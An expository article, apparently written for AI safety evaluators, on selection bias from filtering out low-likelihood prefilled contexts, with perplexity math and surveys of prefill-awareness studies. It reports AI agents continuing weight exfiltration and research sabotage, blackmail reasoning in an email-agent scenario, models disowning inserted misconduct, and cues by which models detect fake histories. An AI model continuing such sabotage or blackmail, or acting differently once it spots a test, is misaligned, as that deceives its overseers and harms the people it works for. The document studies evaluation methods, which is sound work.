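# Selection bias from discarding unlikely forced contexts in AI safety evaluations

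## Forced contexts, likelihood scores and likelihood filters

A forced context is text that an evaluator places in a language model's history, or at the start of its answer, as if the model had written it. Safety evaluators use forced contexts to see what a model does in situations it seldom reaches on its own, such as a task in which it has already begun to sabotage its user's work. The model may assign such text a low probability and may behave unusually after it, so an evaluator may discard the contexts with the lowest likelihood scores. This can introduce selection bias, an error that occurs when the cases kept differ systematically from the cases the result should describe. If the model tends to fail in the discarded contexts, the evaluation will undercount failures.

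Nobody appears to have measured this bias directly on forced contexts. The argument for it draws on algebra, experiments with forced text, and perplexity filters built for other purposes, which do not all support it equally strongly.

### Writing on a model's behalf

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a sentence about the water of Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully", where "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely next words, unlike "refrigerator". To generate an answer, software samples one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends.

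A model receives a conversation as a single text, with markers separating the user's turns from the model's. Nothing checks who wrote the turns labeled as the model's, so an evaluator who controls the text can write anything in them and let the model continue from there. "Prefill" refers to both the inserted text and the act of inserting it.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, insert text in three places. They fabricate a complete earlier turn, or they write part of the reasoning that a model produces before it answers and break off mid-sentence, or they write roughly the first 25 words of the answer. In one of their examples Claude Opus 4.5, which prefers indie games to blockbusters when simply asked, finds an earlier turn in its history that praises blockbusters. The user then asks for a final answer. (It goes back to indie games.)

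Inserted reasoning can strongly change a model's decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that placed reasoning from one decision under the prompt of another, in which the agent had chosen a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the action that originally followed the inserted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the passage ended. It gave the action originally chosen under the prompt a probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

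Text is on-policy if the model sampled it itself in the context at hand, and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, in which an insertion is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the text before it. Other insertions are off-policy, and the paper puts handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts in this group. This definition already contains the idea behind a likelihood filter, because plausibility can be measured as the likelihood the model assigns to the text.

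### A continuation test

Wang and colleagues also describe a safety evaluation that depends entirely on forced contexts. It tests whether a model placed partway through serious misconduct will continue. Some of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

The evaluation used 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents that exfiltrate model weights, sabotage research or access data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether they looked realistic, and the pipeline revised each one until it passed. For each transcript, the evaluators picked a message at random from the last quarter of those that showed evidence of misconduct and cut the transcript just before it. The model under test received the remaining transcript as its own history, along with the original tools, and wrote one continuation. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded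 only the new message, on whether it continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing in about 94% of cases and Claude 4.5 Haiku in about 92%, against about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Acknowledgement was much rarer. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, at about 48%, and most models were below 10%.

When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards whether the earlier messages were its own, it answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. A model may therefore stop, and score well, because it has noticed that the history is fake. Its score would then be weak evidence of what it would do with a real one. The test has no control group that could settle this, because it is hard to get a current model to produce egregious misconduct by itself, which is also why the context is forced. Wang and colleagues note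 that Robert Kirk and colleagues later developed a similar set-up to study whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

Evaluators can also start from a real transcript. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to include stronger signs that the network was real, then ran Claude Mythos 5 on the edited version. The model continued attacking, although it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm.

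The realism of the 500 transcripts was judged only by a second model, Claude Sonnet 4. It may classify a transcript as realistic even though GPT-5.2, the tested model that has to continue it, would almost never have written it. An evaluator needs the tested model's own probabilities to detect this.

### Likelihood, surprisal and perplexity

Let $h$ stand for the history and $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_n)$ for a forced text of $n$ tokens. The likelihood of the text is the probability that the model assigns to it, given what comes before it:

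$$L(y \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid h, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ means the tokens of the forced text that precede token $i$. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same product for the probability that a model generates a particular completion. The formula also applies to text that the model did not generate, because the software can look up the probability the model gave to each token the evaluator supplied instead of sampling a token.

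Products of many small numbers are awkward, so people usually work with logarithms. The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats:

$$s_i = -\ln p(y_i \mid h, y_{<i})$$

A token with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of about 4.6. The surprisals of a text's tokens add up to $-\ln L(y \mid h)$. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses this sum, which it calls negative log-likelihood, to measure how unlikely a trained agent's actions are under the model from before training, with the history held fixed.

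Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid h) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right) = L(y \mid h)^{-1/n}$$

A higher score means the text is less expected. For example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and report back, and the evaluator forces the report "I deleted everything". The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity each word is one token.

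| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| deleted | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| everything | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The likelihood is 0.50 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.001. The surprisals sum to 6.91 and average 2.30, which gives a perplexity of 10, the same as if each token had been one of ten equally likely options. If the forced report is instead "I sorted everything", with invented probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25, its likelihood is 0.05 and its perplexity is about 2.7.

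Total and average surprisal can rank texts differently, because every extra token adds to the total. EleutherAI, a research group, inserted reasoning about cheating into a model working on coding problems. For the most natural kind of insertion, the model's log-probability (total surprisal with the sign reversed) averaged −15.8 for the first five words and −145.9 for the first hundred. The longer insertion is far less likely by the total, but its surprisal per word is lower, at about 1.5 compared with about 3.2.

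### The filter as a rule

A likelihood filter scores a forced text under the model, compares the score with a threshold, and keeps or discards the context accordingly. With perplexity as the score and $\delta$ as the threshold:

$$\text{keep } y \text{ if } \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid h) \le \delta, \text{ otherwise discard it}$$

At a threshold of 5, the filter keeps "I sorted everything" and discards "I deleted everything", the report in which the agent has already done damage.

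The history in the formula has to be the history that the model will see in the test. In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a faulty step in an agent's work using feedback and information about the correct outcome. When they score the rewritten step, they keep only the history that the agent could observe. An evaluator who prompts a model to write sabotage likewise needs to remove the prompt before scoring, since the text will look much more probable if the instruction to write it is still there.

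### What an evaluator may want to know

Whether such a rule does harm depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Let $P(c)$ be how often a context $c$ arises in use, and $f(c)$ the probability that the model fails in it.

The natural failure rate is how often the model fails when contexts arise as they do in use:

$$F_{\text{natural}} = \sum_{c} P(c)\, f(c)$$

The conditional failure rate is how often it fails once it is in a specified situation $S$, however rare that situation is:

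$$F_{S} = \sum_{c \in S} P(c \mid S)\, f(c)$$

The worst case found is the highest $f(c)$ among the contexts that the evaluator tried.

Engineers who test cars and aircraft have long distinguished between similar aims. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates estimating the probability of failure from falsification, the search for any failure. For language models, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that deployment risk may average over many inputs, and then studies the rare outputs that can follow a single fixed input.

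Suppose, for example, that an agent arrives at a half-finished act of sabotage in one task out of 100,000, and that it then continues the sabotage 30% of the time. This situation adds three failures per million tasks to the natural failure rate. A filter that discards every such context lowers an estimate of that rate by 0.0003 percentage points, which few evaluations could detect. But the conditional failure rate of 30% can no longer be computed, because no cases remain.

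A failure rate of three per million still matters for a widely used model, because it means 30 failures in ten million tasks. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address how a model can look safe in a small test and fail when it handles billions of requests. They study how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour and find that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts therefore depend on the extreme cases, which an average over typical queries would hide.

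Filtering also harms falsification, in a simpler way. The maximum over the surviving contexts can't exceed the maximum over all contexts, so filtering either leaves the worst case found unchanged or makes it look milder. An evaluator may reasonably reply that a failure after text the model would never write is of little interest. The 2020 survey also describes a task that addresses this concern, most-likely failure analysis, which looks for the failure with the highest likelihood. This task uses likelihood to rank failures, without first discarding any below a cut-off.

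The filter is most justified when forced text merely stands in for ordinary text that the evaluator could have sampled with more effort. Removing unlikely contexts then brings the test closer to normal use. Filtering alone still doesn't give a natural failure rate, because evaluators choose forced contexts for their interest, not their frequency. All 500 transcripts in the continuation test show misconduct, for example, so Claude 3 Haiku's 42% doesn't measure how often that model misbehaves in use. If the goal is to estimate a conditional failure rate, the filter helps when a low likelihood comes from clumsy wording and hurts when it comes from the situation itself, and the score alone doesn't separate the two.

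### Where such filters are in use

Most documented likelihood filters work on training data. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a standard method for cleaning web text, in which a small model of 137 million parameters scores each document and developers discard those whose perplexity is farthest from the median. This removes text that is too predictable as well as text that is too strange. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) sets only an upper limit on perplexity. It starts with 5,733 pairs of better and worse answers that a model generated for its own training, and drops a pair if either answer exceeds the limit, aiming to keep about 95% of the data. The average perplexity before filtering was just under 1.8, an example of how low perplexity can be for text that a model wrote itself. Developers have also proposed perplexity filters for incoming prompts, to defend against the garbled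 strings that some attacks use.

The closest match to a filter on forced assistant text is that of Chen and colleagues, who score a rewritten step of the agent's own work and keep it only if its perplexity is at most 5. They use the filter in training, where improbable text makes the updates to the model unstable. Without it, first-attempt success on a telecoms customer-service benchmark fell from 61.4% to 54.4%. An evaluation doesn't update the model, so instability is not a reason to filter there. Discarding a case from an evaluation also changes the number that readers will take as the model's failure rate, whereas discarding a useful training example loses some learning signal.

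A few searches found no published safety evaluation that discards forced assistant text for its low likelihood. This is weak evidence that none exists, since an evaluator could easily apply such a filter during data cleaning and not report it. Related published work handles the problem in other ways. Macar and colleagues sample replacement sentences from the model itself and select among them by meaning. EleutherAI computes the tested model's probability for each inserted passage and uses it as an importance weight, a factor that corrects for testing a case more or less often than it occurs, so it needs no cut-off.

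## Why evaluators filter out text the model would not have written

A model that behaves well in a forced context because it has noticed the fake history may still behave badly when the history is real. The evaluation would then undercount its failures. Evaluators discard the least natural text to try to prevent this.

Some evidence suggests that a model's behavior depends on whether it believes it wrote the earlier text. Wang and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2025 finding that Claude Opus 4, once it believed it had begun copying itself out of its developer's control (self-exfiltration), would generally continue. Anthropic described this as a kind of over-deference to a past instance of the model. If that is right, a model that doesn't believe it took the earlier steps has less to defer to, and unconvincing transcripts will make it look safer than it is.

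### How often models notice

Wang and colleagues measure prefill detection, in which the model responds, when asked, that it did not write the inserted text. They separately measure prefill resistance, in which its output departs from the direction of that text, whether or not it mentions authorship.

Harmful text makes both hard to interpret, because a model may refuse to continue a plan for world domination without suspecting that anyone tampered with its history. The main benchmark therefore uses low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers mountains or beaches. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of them, and 1,527 remained after deduplication. Each question came in seven phrasings and counted for a model only if it chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 questions. Eight models had enough stable preferences and allowed prefilling.

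In the main experiment, the tested model wrote the inserted text itself, under an instruction to argue for one of the two options. The text was still off-policy because that instruction was no longer in the context when the text was inserted. The researchers placed the text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in a complete earlier turn. GPT-5 judged whether the model's final position differed from the inserted one. The researchers then asked the model whether any of its earlier content came from someone else, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

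These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its usual preference:

| Place of insertion | Answered "not me" | Answered "not me" but had followed the text | Turned away from the text but answered "me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The model never answered "not me" about untouched text, so the detections are not just a habit of denial. It resisted 48.6% of the inserted reasoning. But detection and resistance were only weakly correlated, at 0.08 across all models, places and directions. Whether a model claims or disowns a text is therefore a poor predictor of how the text affected its behavior.

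Detection rates depend heavily on the question. With more help, such as room to reason or a description of how prefilling works, Claude Opus 4.5 detected up to 95% of the inserted reasoning. Detection fell in every condition when the question didn't mention tampering and only asked whether the model had written every word. A warning at the start of the conversation raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, but it also made the model more likely to abandon answers it had written itself. With a complete earlier turn, this happened in 12% of untouched cases, up from 1%.

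Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) detected almost nothing when asked the standard question, so a filter meant to prevent detection makes little difference for them. The worry applies most strongly to the Claude models, and perhaps to newer models that nobody has tested this way.

### Misconduct without a control group

Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the transcripts in the continuation test 88% of the time, a far higher rate than any in the table. It was correct each time, but a model that disowned any misconduct, including its own, would score just as well. Without a control group, the test can't rule out that Opus 4.5 was doing this.

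Results on harmless transcripts suggest that a model's "not me" answer may depend on more than who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues showed models a series of attempts to fix software bugs and asked who had made them. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost regardless of the author, and denied making most of its own successful attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim an attempt if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to remember the whole thought process behind a fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that takes credit for other models' successes might also deny responsibility for misconduct, regardless of who committed it.

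A second benchmark, with 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking, shows that a model can reject a text without recognizing it as foreign. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the inserted reasoning on this benchmark, compared with 48.7% on the everyday questions. But its balanced detection accuracy, the average of its accuracy on inserted and untouched text, was only 52.7%, compared with 67.2% on the everyday questions and 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues examined 493 continuations that rejected the inserted text, and in essentially none of them did the model deny having written it. Instead, the model complained that the question was leading or called its previous answer a mistake.

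A model that corrects a bad thought it treats as its own would presumably also correct one it generated itself, so this kind of resistance may be representative of its normal behaviour. An evaluator who treats every reversal as a sign of an unnatural context discards some of the behaviour the test was meant to measure.

### What happens when nobody asks

Wang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison with 2,772 items built from 198 existing conversations on subjects such as coding and creative writing. In each item, one assistant turn was either the original or a replacement from another source, usually one of six other models. They tested all 14 models on the same items.

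Some models could pick out the replacements when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% chance of rating a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one. For GPT-4o and two smaller GPT models, the chance was below 50%, so they tended to rate the originals as more suspicious.

Then the researchers simply asked each model to continue the conversation. Fewer than 1% of the continuations from any model mentioned tampering. The models continued without questioning the earlier text about as often after a replaced turn as after an original one; the rates differed by roughly three percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.5 objected in one conversation, where the inserted turn had the assistant boasting about identity theft, but Wang and colleagues present this as a hand-picked example.

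This weakens the case for filtering, though less than it may seem. The original turns came from public datasets rather than the tested models, so the comparison measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't belong, not whether it recognizes its own writing. A model may also notice something and adjust without mentioning it, as the many silent reversals on the preference questions suggest. And few of these conversations resemble an agent halfway through sabotage. Still, models usually show no visible reaction to foreign text in an ordinary conversation, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that it spoils every test.

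### Inserted sentences that get ignored

There is also a reason to filter that doesn't depend on detection. An inserted thought that doesn't fit the model's earlier reasoning may have no effect, even if the same thought would have changed the model's conclusion had it arisen naturally. The forced context would then understate the effect of the situation it is meant to create.

Macar and colleagues tested this in a scenario where a model running a company's email learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They took reasoning that ended in blackmail and inserted a sentence that might deter the blackmail, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy comparison, they sampled a batch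 of possible next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and chose ones with the intended meaning.

They then compared the 128 characters before the insertion with the 128 after it, and counted the insertion as having "no effect" if the model continued its previous line of thought without acknowledging the new sentence. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no effect, as did 26.1% of those from other models and 27.6% of those from the same model's other runs, but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. In a similar scenario about whistleblowing, the off-policy figures ranged from 14.0% to 25.7%, and the resampled figure was 7.1%. Effects on the final decision differed more. Off-policy sentences barely changed the blackmail rate overall, whereas resampled ones reduced it by up to 100%.

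The result for sentences from the same model's other runs is the most relevant to likelihood filters. The model wrote these sentences itself, probably in its usual style, yet they did no better than handwritten ones. A sentence's fit with the preceding text therefore seems to matter more than who wrote it. This favors scoring a text given its history, as a likelihood filter does, over checking its source.

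However, resampled sentences changed the model's plan only slightly more often than the three off-policy kinds did, in 67.4% of blackmail cases compared with 62.0% to 64.7%. Most of the gap in the local results comes from cases where the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan, which happened 21.1% of the time with resampled sentences and about 10% of the time with the others.

The two groups differ in relevance as well as likelihood. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds to a specific idea the model has just written, while a typical handwritten one, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go anywhere. Resampled sentences may work better because they are more relevant, and the experiment can't separate relevance from likelihood.

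### Improbable text can still steer a model

Another set of experiments, which aimed to steer reasoning models by editing their reasoning as they wrote it, had nearly the opposite result. The experimenters tried three methods on DeepSeek R1 and two other models, in five settings that included blackmail and cheating on coding tasks. One method inserted prewritten sentences at random points, on average about once every tenth of the reasoning. Another replaced certain phrases with prewritten text when they appeared. The third was on-policy resampling. Random insertion worked best in most settings, even though the models would hardly ever have written the inserted sentences themselves. Resampling was ineffective in all five.

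The conflict with Macar and colleagues is mostly about what "resampling" means. They searched many samples for a sentence that introduced a new thought, and put that sentence into the reasoning. The steering experiments used resampling only to remove listed words. When a word such as "leverage" appeared in the blackmail setting, the software regenerated from the text before it, up to ten times, until the word was gone. A model that is already planning blackmail can easily describe the plan in other words, and the experimenters found that it did.

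Macar and colleagues also ran a removal experiment, but they removed a sentence's meaning rather than just its wording. They kept only the continuations in which nothing similar to the deleted sentence reappeared. Under this stricter condition, sentences that formulated a plan had a relatively large influence on the outcome. So resampling can change behaviour, as long as it changes the content of the reasoning.

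The number of insertions may matter too. In one steering example, DeepSeek R1 was considering a request for advice on insurance fraud. The experimenters replaced its first statement of refusal with a promise to help, but it went on to reason that it should refuse. It complied after a second replacement. An evaluator who inserts a single sentence and sees no effect may therefore conclude too quickly that off-policy text doesn't influence the model.

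None of this shows that behaviour after improbable text is representative. A steering experiment succeeds when the inserted text changes the model's behaviour, while an evaluator wants to know how the model behaves in situations that could arise without that intervention. The steering results are evidence against the claim that improbable text has little effect, but such text may still distort what follows.

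### A mathematical bound and its limits

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) gives a formal argument that off-policy tests can mislead. It compares the risk of a model that writes its own responses with the risk measured on responses from a fixed source. The comparison uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

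Let $P$ be the distribution of prompts together with the model's own responses, and $Q$ the distribution of the same prompts with responses from the fixed source. Let each response have a loss between 0 and $\ell_{\max}$, and let $R_{\text{on}}$ and $R_{\text{off}}$ be the average losses under $P$ and $Q$. Then:

$$\left|R_{\text{on}} - R_{\text{off}}\right| \le 2\,\ell_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

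Razeghi considers benchmarks that score ready-made answers. The inequality also covers forced contexts if we treat the forced text as the "response" and define its loss as the probability that the model fails when it continues from that text. Because this loss lies between 0 and 1, the factor of 2 is unnecessary, and the two failure rates can differ by at most the total variation distance.

This looks like a good argument for filtering, because forced text that is closer to the model's own should leave less room for error. The difficulty is that the distance is nearly always close to its maximum. Suppose the evaluator always forces the same text $y$ after a history $h$. The source gives that text a probability of 1 and the model gives it its likelihood $L(y \mid h)$, so:

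$$\mathrm{TV} = 1 - L(y \mid h)$$

The invented report "I deleted everything" had a likelihood of 0.001, so the bound allows the two failure rates to differ by up to 99.9 percentage points. The bound is nearly as useless for "I sorted everything", a much more natural report with a likelihood of 0.05, because it still allows a difference of up to 95 points.

Longer texts make this worse. A passage of 100 tokens with a perplexity of 1.8 is very predictable, yet its likelihood is 1.8 to the power of −100, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. The distance is then almost exactly 1, as it would be for gibberish. Using many texts hardly helps. If the evaluator draws from 500 such passages for the same history, their likelihoods add up to about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, and the distance is at least 1 minus that sum. Discarding the least likely half would not noticeably change this bound.

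Total variation distance depends on the process that produces the texts, so an evaluator can't calculate it from the likelihood of a single text. If the evaluator sampled the passages from the model itself, the distance would be 0, even though each passage would still be extremely unlikely. A filter judges each text by its likelihood, so the bound can't justify a particular threshold.

The bound is also only an upper limit on the gap between on-policy and off-policy rates. If a model continues sabotage 30% of the time regardless of how the first steps came about, the two rates are equal however far the forced contexts are from the model's own. Razeghi proves that some bounded loss always reaches the limit, but an evaluator cares about one particular loss, for which the gap may be small. The result is a good reason not to treat a score on forced contexts as a failure rate in use, but it gives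 no reason to prefer likely forced texts to unlikely ones.

### Whether likelihood is the right thing to filter on

Wang and colleagues found that detection and resistance have different causes, which weakens the case for using a likelihood filter to reduce both. That case assumes that both increase steadily as a text becomes less likely. In one experiment, other models reworded the inserted text but kept its arguments. The rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, by 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no difference to detection by Gemini 3 Flash and had little consistent effect on resistance in any model.

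The direction of the argument had the opposite pattern. When the text argued against a model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose in all eight models, by factors of 6.5 to 32.4. The odds of detection rose much less in the Claude models, by factors of about 1.7 to 1.8, and the increase for Claude Haiku 4.5 was not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash again differed, with the odds of detection rising by a factor of 3.7.

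A likelihood score doesn't distinguish unfamiliar wording from a conclusion the model would resist, so an evaluator worried about detection is better off repairing the wording. When the author of the inserted text was first shown five examples of the tested model's ordinary answers, detection by Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning, from 35% to zero for the start of an answer, and from 9% to zero for an earlier turn. Resistance fell less, since it depends mainly on what the text argues. This repair needs real examples. In the comparison of 2,772 items, the injecting models were only told to imitate another model's style, and several tested models found the imitations slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements.

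Some of the cues that models used have little to do with writing. When Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 explain its "not me" answers, 97% of the explanations for inserted reasoning mentioned an odd structure. The main giveaway was a visible marker at the start of the reasoning, which the model rarely produces in reply to a casual question. Outsiders can't write into a closed model's hidden reasoning, so the researchers used the marker to imitate it in the visible answer.

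Another cue came from a software fault. Inspect, a program for running evaluations, added a tag with an encoded message identifier to some of GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved transcripts. People reading the transcripts in the program's viewer couldn't see the tags, but the tested model could, and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence. Removing them shifted its answers about authorship by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts, and by 8.5 points in the other direction on a small set of coding transcripts.

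A likelihood filter could fail here in two ways. If the evaluator scores the transcript as the viewer displays it, the scored text doesn't include the tag, and the case passes. If the evaluator scores the raw request, the tag's random-looking characters may raise the perplexity enough that the filter discards the case, although deleting the tag would have fixed it. Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the raw requests, which would reveal the fault without any scoring.

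They also tried absurd rewrites, which give a rough idea of how loosely detection may be tied to improbability. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the inserted texts in pirate dialect, all-caps shouting, and a cutesy internet style full of stutters and misspellings. Few models would be likely to answer a question about tea or coffee in these styles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nearly all of the rewritten texts. Gemma 3 27B flagged 33% of the pirate texts, 1% of the all-caps texts and 96% of the cutesy texts. DeepSeek V3 flagged none of the pirate or all-caps texts and 7.5% of the cutesy ones. Such styles may also draw a model into role-play, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the main results.

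Neither the paper nor its appendices report a likelihood, perplexity or log-probability for any inserted text, so readers can only guess how improbable these texts were for each model. The claim that models react to unlikely text, and not just to foreign text, is therefore an inference. A direct test would score each inserted text under the tested model and check whether detection and resistance rise with surprisal when the direction of the argument stays the same. Resistance would be easy to study, because three of the eight models have open weights and anyone can compute their probabilities. Detection would be harder, because those three models detected almost nothing in ordinary wording, and the models that detected the most are Claude models, for which outside researchers would probably need Anthropic's help.

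## What a likelihood score measures and what it misses

To score a forced text, an evaluator has to choose between a total and an average, pick the model that does the scoring, put the text in that model's format, and decide which tokens count. The same text can pass or fail depending on these choices. Even with sensible choices, the score only measures how predictable the text is to the scoring model, and a model's own writing isn't always predictable.

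### Correcting for length

Total likelihood falls with nearly every added token, so it largely measures length. Suppose each token in two ordinary texts has a probability of about 37% (a surprisal of 1 nat). If one text has 20 tokens and the other has 200, their likelihoods are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. A fixed cut-off between those values would discard the longer text, although no part of it is unusual. Perplexity corrects for length and is 2.7 for both texts.

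Dividing by length doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) examined HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a short passage. They took the ending with the highest average log-likelihood per token as the model's choice, and found that longer endings tended to get higher averages. They explain that the first tokens of any text are hard to predict and that later ones get easier as context builds up. EleutherAI's inserted passages fit this explanation, since their surprisal per word fell as they grew longer.

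Some of the correlation in HellaSwag may have a different cause. The correct endings come from existing texts, while an early language model wrote the wrong ones, which are often shorter. Length matters for the results. Llama 3.2 1B chose correctly 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest and 59% of the time when it wasn't. Total log-likelihood and log-likelihood per byte also correlated with length.

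A perplexity limit puts short prefills at a disadvantage when the first tokens of a text have higher surprisal than later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first ten tokens have a surprisal of 3 nats each and all later tokens have 0.8. The first 25 tokens then have a perplexity of 5.4, and the first 200 have a perplexity of 2.5. A filter with a limit of 5 discards the 25-token prefill but keeps the 200-token one, although both begin with the same words. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing only texts of similar length.

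### What an average hides

Averaging can also hide a few very unlikely tokens among many ordinary ones. In one invented context of 100 tokens, an agent describes routine file maintenance in its usual manner, except for five tokens in which it decides to delete the backups. The 95 routine tokens have a surprisal of 0.5 nats each and the other five have 8 nats each, for an average of 0.875 nats per token. A second invented context of the same length is a harmless summary in a style that the model doesn't normally use. Its average is higher, because every token has a surprisal of 1.2 nats.

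| Score | Backups deleted | Harmless, foreign style |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 87.5 nats | 120 nats |
| Perplexity | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.03% | 30% |
| Perplexity of the least likely 10-token window | 70 | 3.3 |

A filter with a perplexity limit of 3 keeps the first context and discards the second. If the filter is meant to remove things the model wouldn't do, both decisions are wrong. The model gives a joint probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to the five tokens in the first context where the agent turns to the backups, but the routine text around them keeps the context's overall perplexity under the limit.

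Whether a context is kept therefore depends on how much routine text it includes. With the same surprisals, perplexity is just above 3 for a context of 62 tokens and just below 3 for one of 63. An evaluator can keep a case that would otherwise be discarded by starting the transcript slightly earlier, without changing the decisive act.

Scoring each context by its least likely token would separate these two examples correctly, but it creates another length problem. Sampling occasionally produces a rare token, and a longer text has more chances to contain one. If tokens with a probability below 0.03% together make up 0.5% of what a model writes, 39% of its 100-token texts and 92% of its 500-token texts will contain at least one. The 0.5% is invented, and the calculation treats the tokens as independent. A rule that discards every text containing such a token would remove most of the model's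 long texts, often because of an unusual name or number.

As a compromise, the evaluator can average the surprisal over a moving window of, say, ten tokens and use the highest result. The figure of 70 in the table applies when the five decisive tokens are adjacent. If they are 20 tokens apart, no window contains more than one of them, and the highest window has a perplexity of only 3.5, barely above that of the harmless summary. A window therefore works well only when the unusual content is concentrated in one phrase.

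Each of these scores applies to one exact wording. A model may have many ways to report that it deleted some files, and their probabilities add up. If it has 1,000 such wordings, each with a probability of 0.02%, it reports a deletion 20% of the time, even though each wording is rare. The harmless summary may likewise be a rare wording of something the model often says. To estimate how likely the content is, an evaluator would have to sample many continuations and count the ones with the same meaning.

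### A model's own text is not its most likely text

A filter with only an upper limit on perplexity treats the lowest scores as the most natural. But because software samples each token according to its probability, less likely tokens appear too. If $p(v)$ is the probability of each possible next token $v$, the expected surprisal of the sampled token is the entropy of the distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v) \ln p(v)$$

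At any step, the most likely token has the lowest surprisal, and that surprisal can't be higher than the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. It is usually well below the entropy when the model has several reasonable ways to continue.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet almost anyone who saw 100 heads would doubt that the coin had produced them, because mixed sequences are so much more numerous that nearly all real results are mixed. The perplexity of 100 heads is 1.67, while that of a typical sequence is about 1.96.

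Meister and colleagues cite a machine translation experiment in which the model's most likely output was usually an empty string. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that people perceive text as human-like when its total surprisal is close to the entropy of the language, and as unnatural when it is far above or below. The paper also notes that the mathematics of typical sequences relies on assumptions about random processes that text generation doesn't satisfy. The proposal is therefore a hypothesis about language, and evaluators can't use it to calculate exactly what surprisal natural text should have.

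The entropy also depends on what the model is writing. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), which trains models to write a sequence of emotions before each answer, points out that perplexity has no universal scale. It gives 17.5 per word as an example of a strong language model's perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, while its own models, which write in a restricted format, mostly score in single digits. An agent's transcript mixes ordinary prose with text in restricted formats. A perplexity of 3 could be normal for a paragraph of planning but odd for a command whose format leaves almost no choice.

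Information theory also shows when foreign text will look more natural than a model's own. If a source $q$ writes the text and the model $p$ scores it, the expected surprisal has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\ln p(y)\right] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

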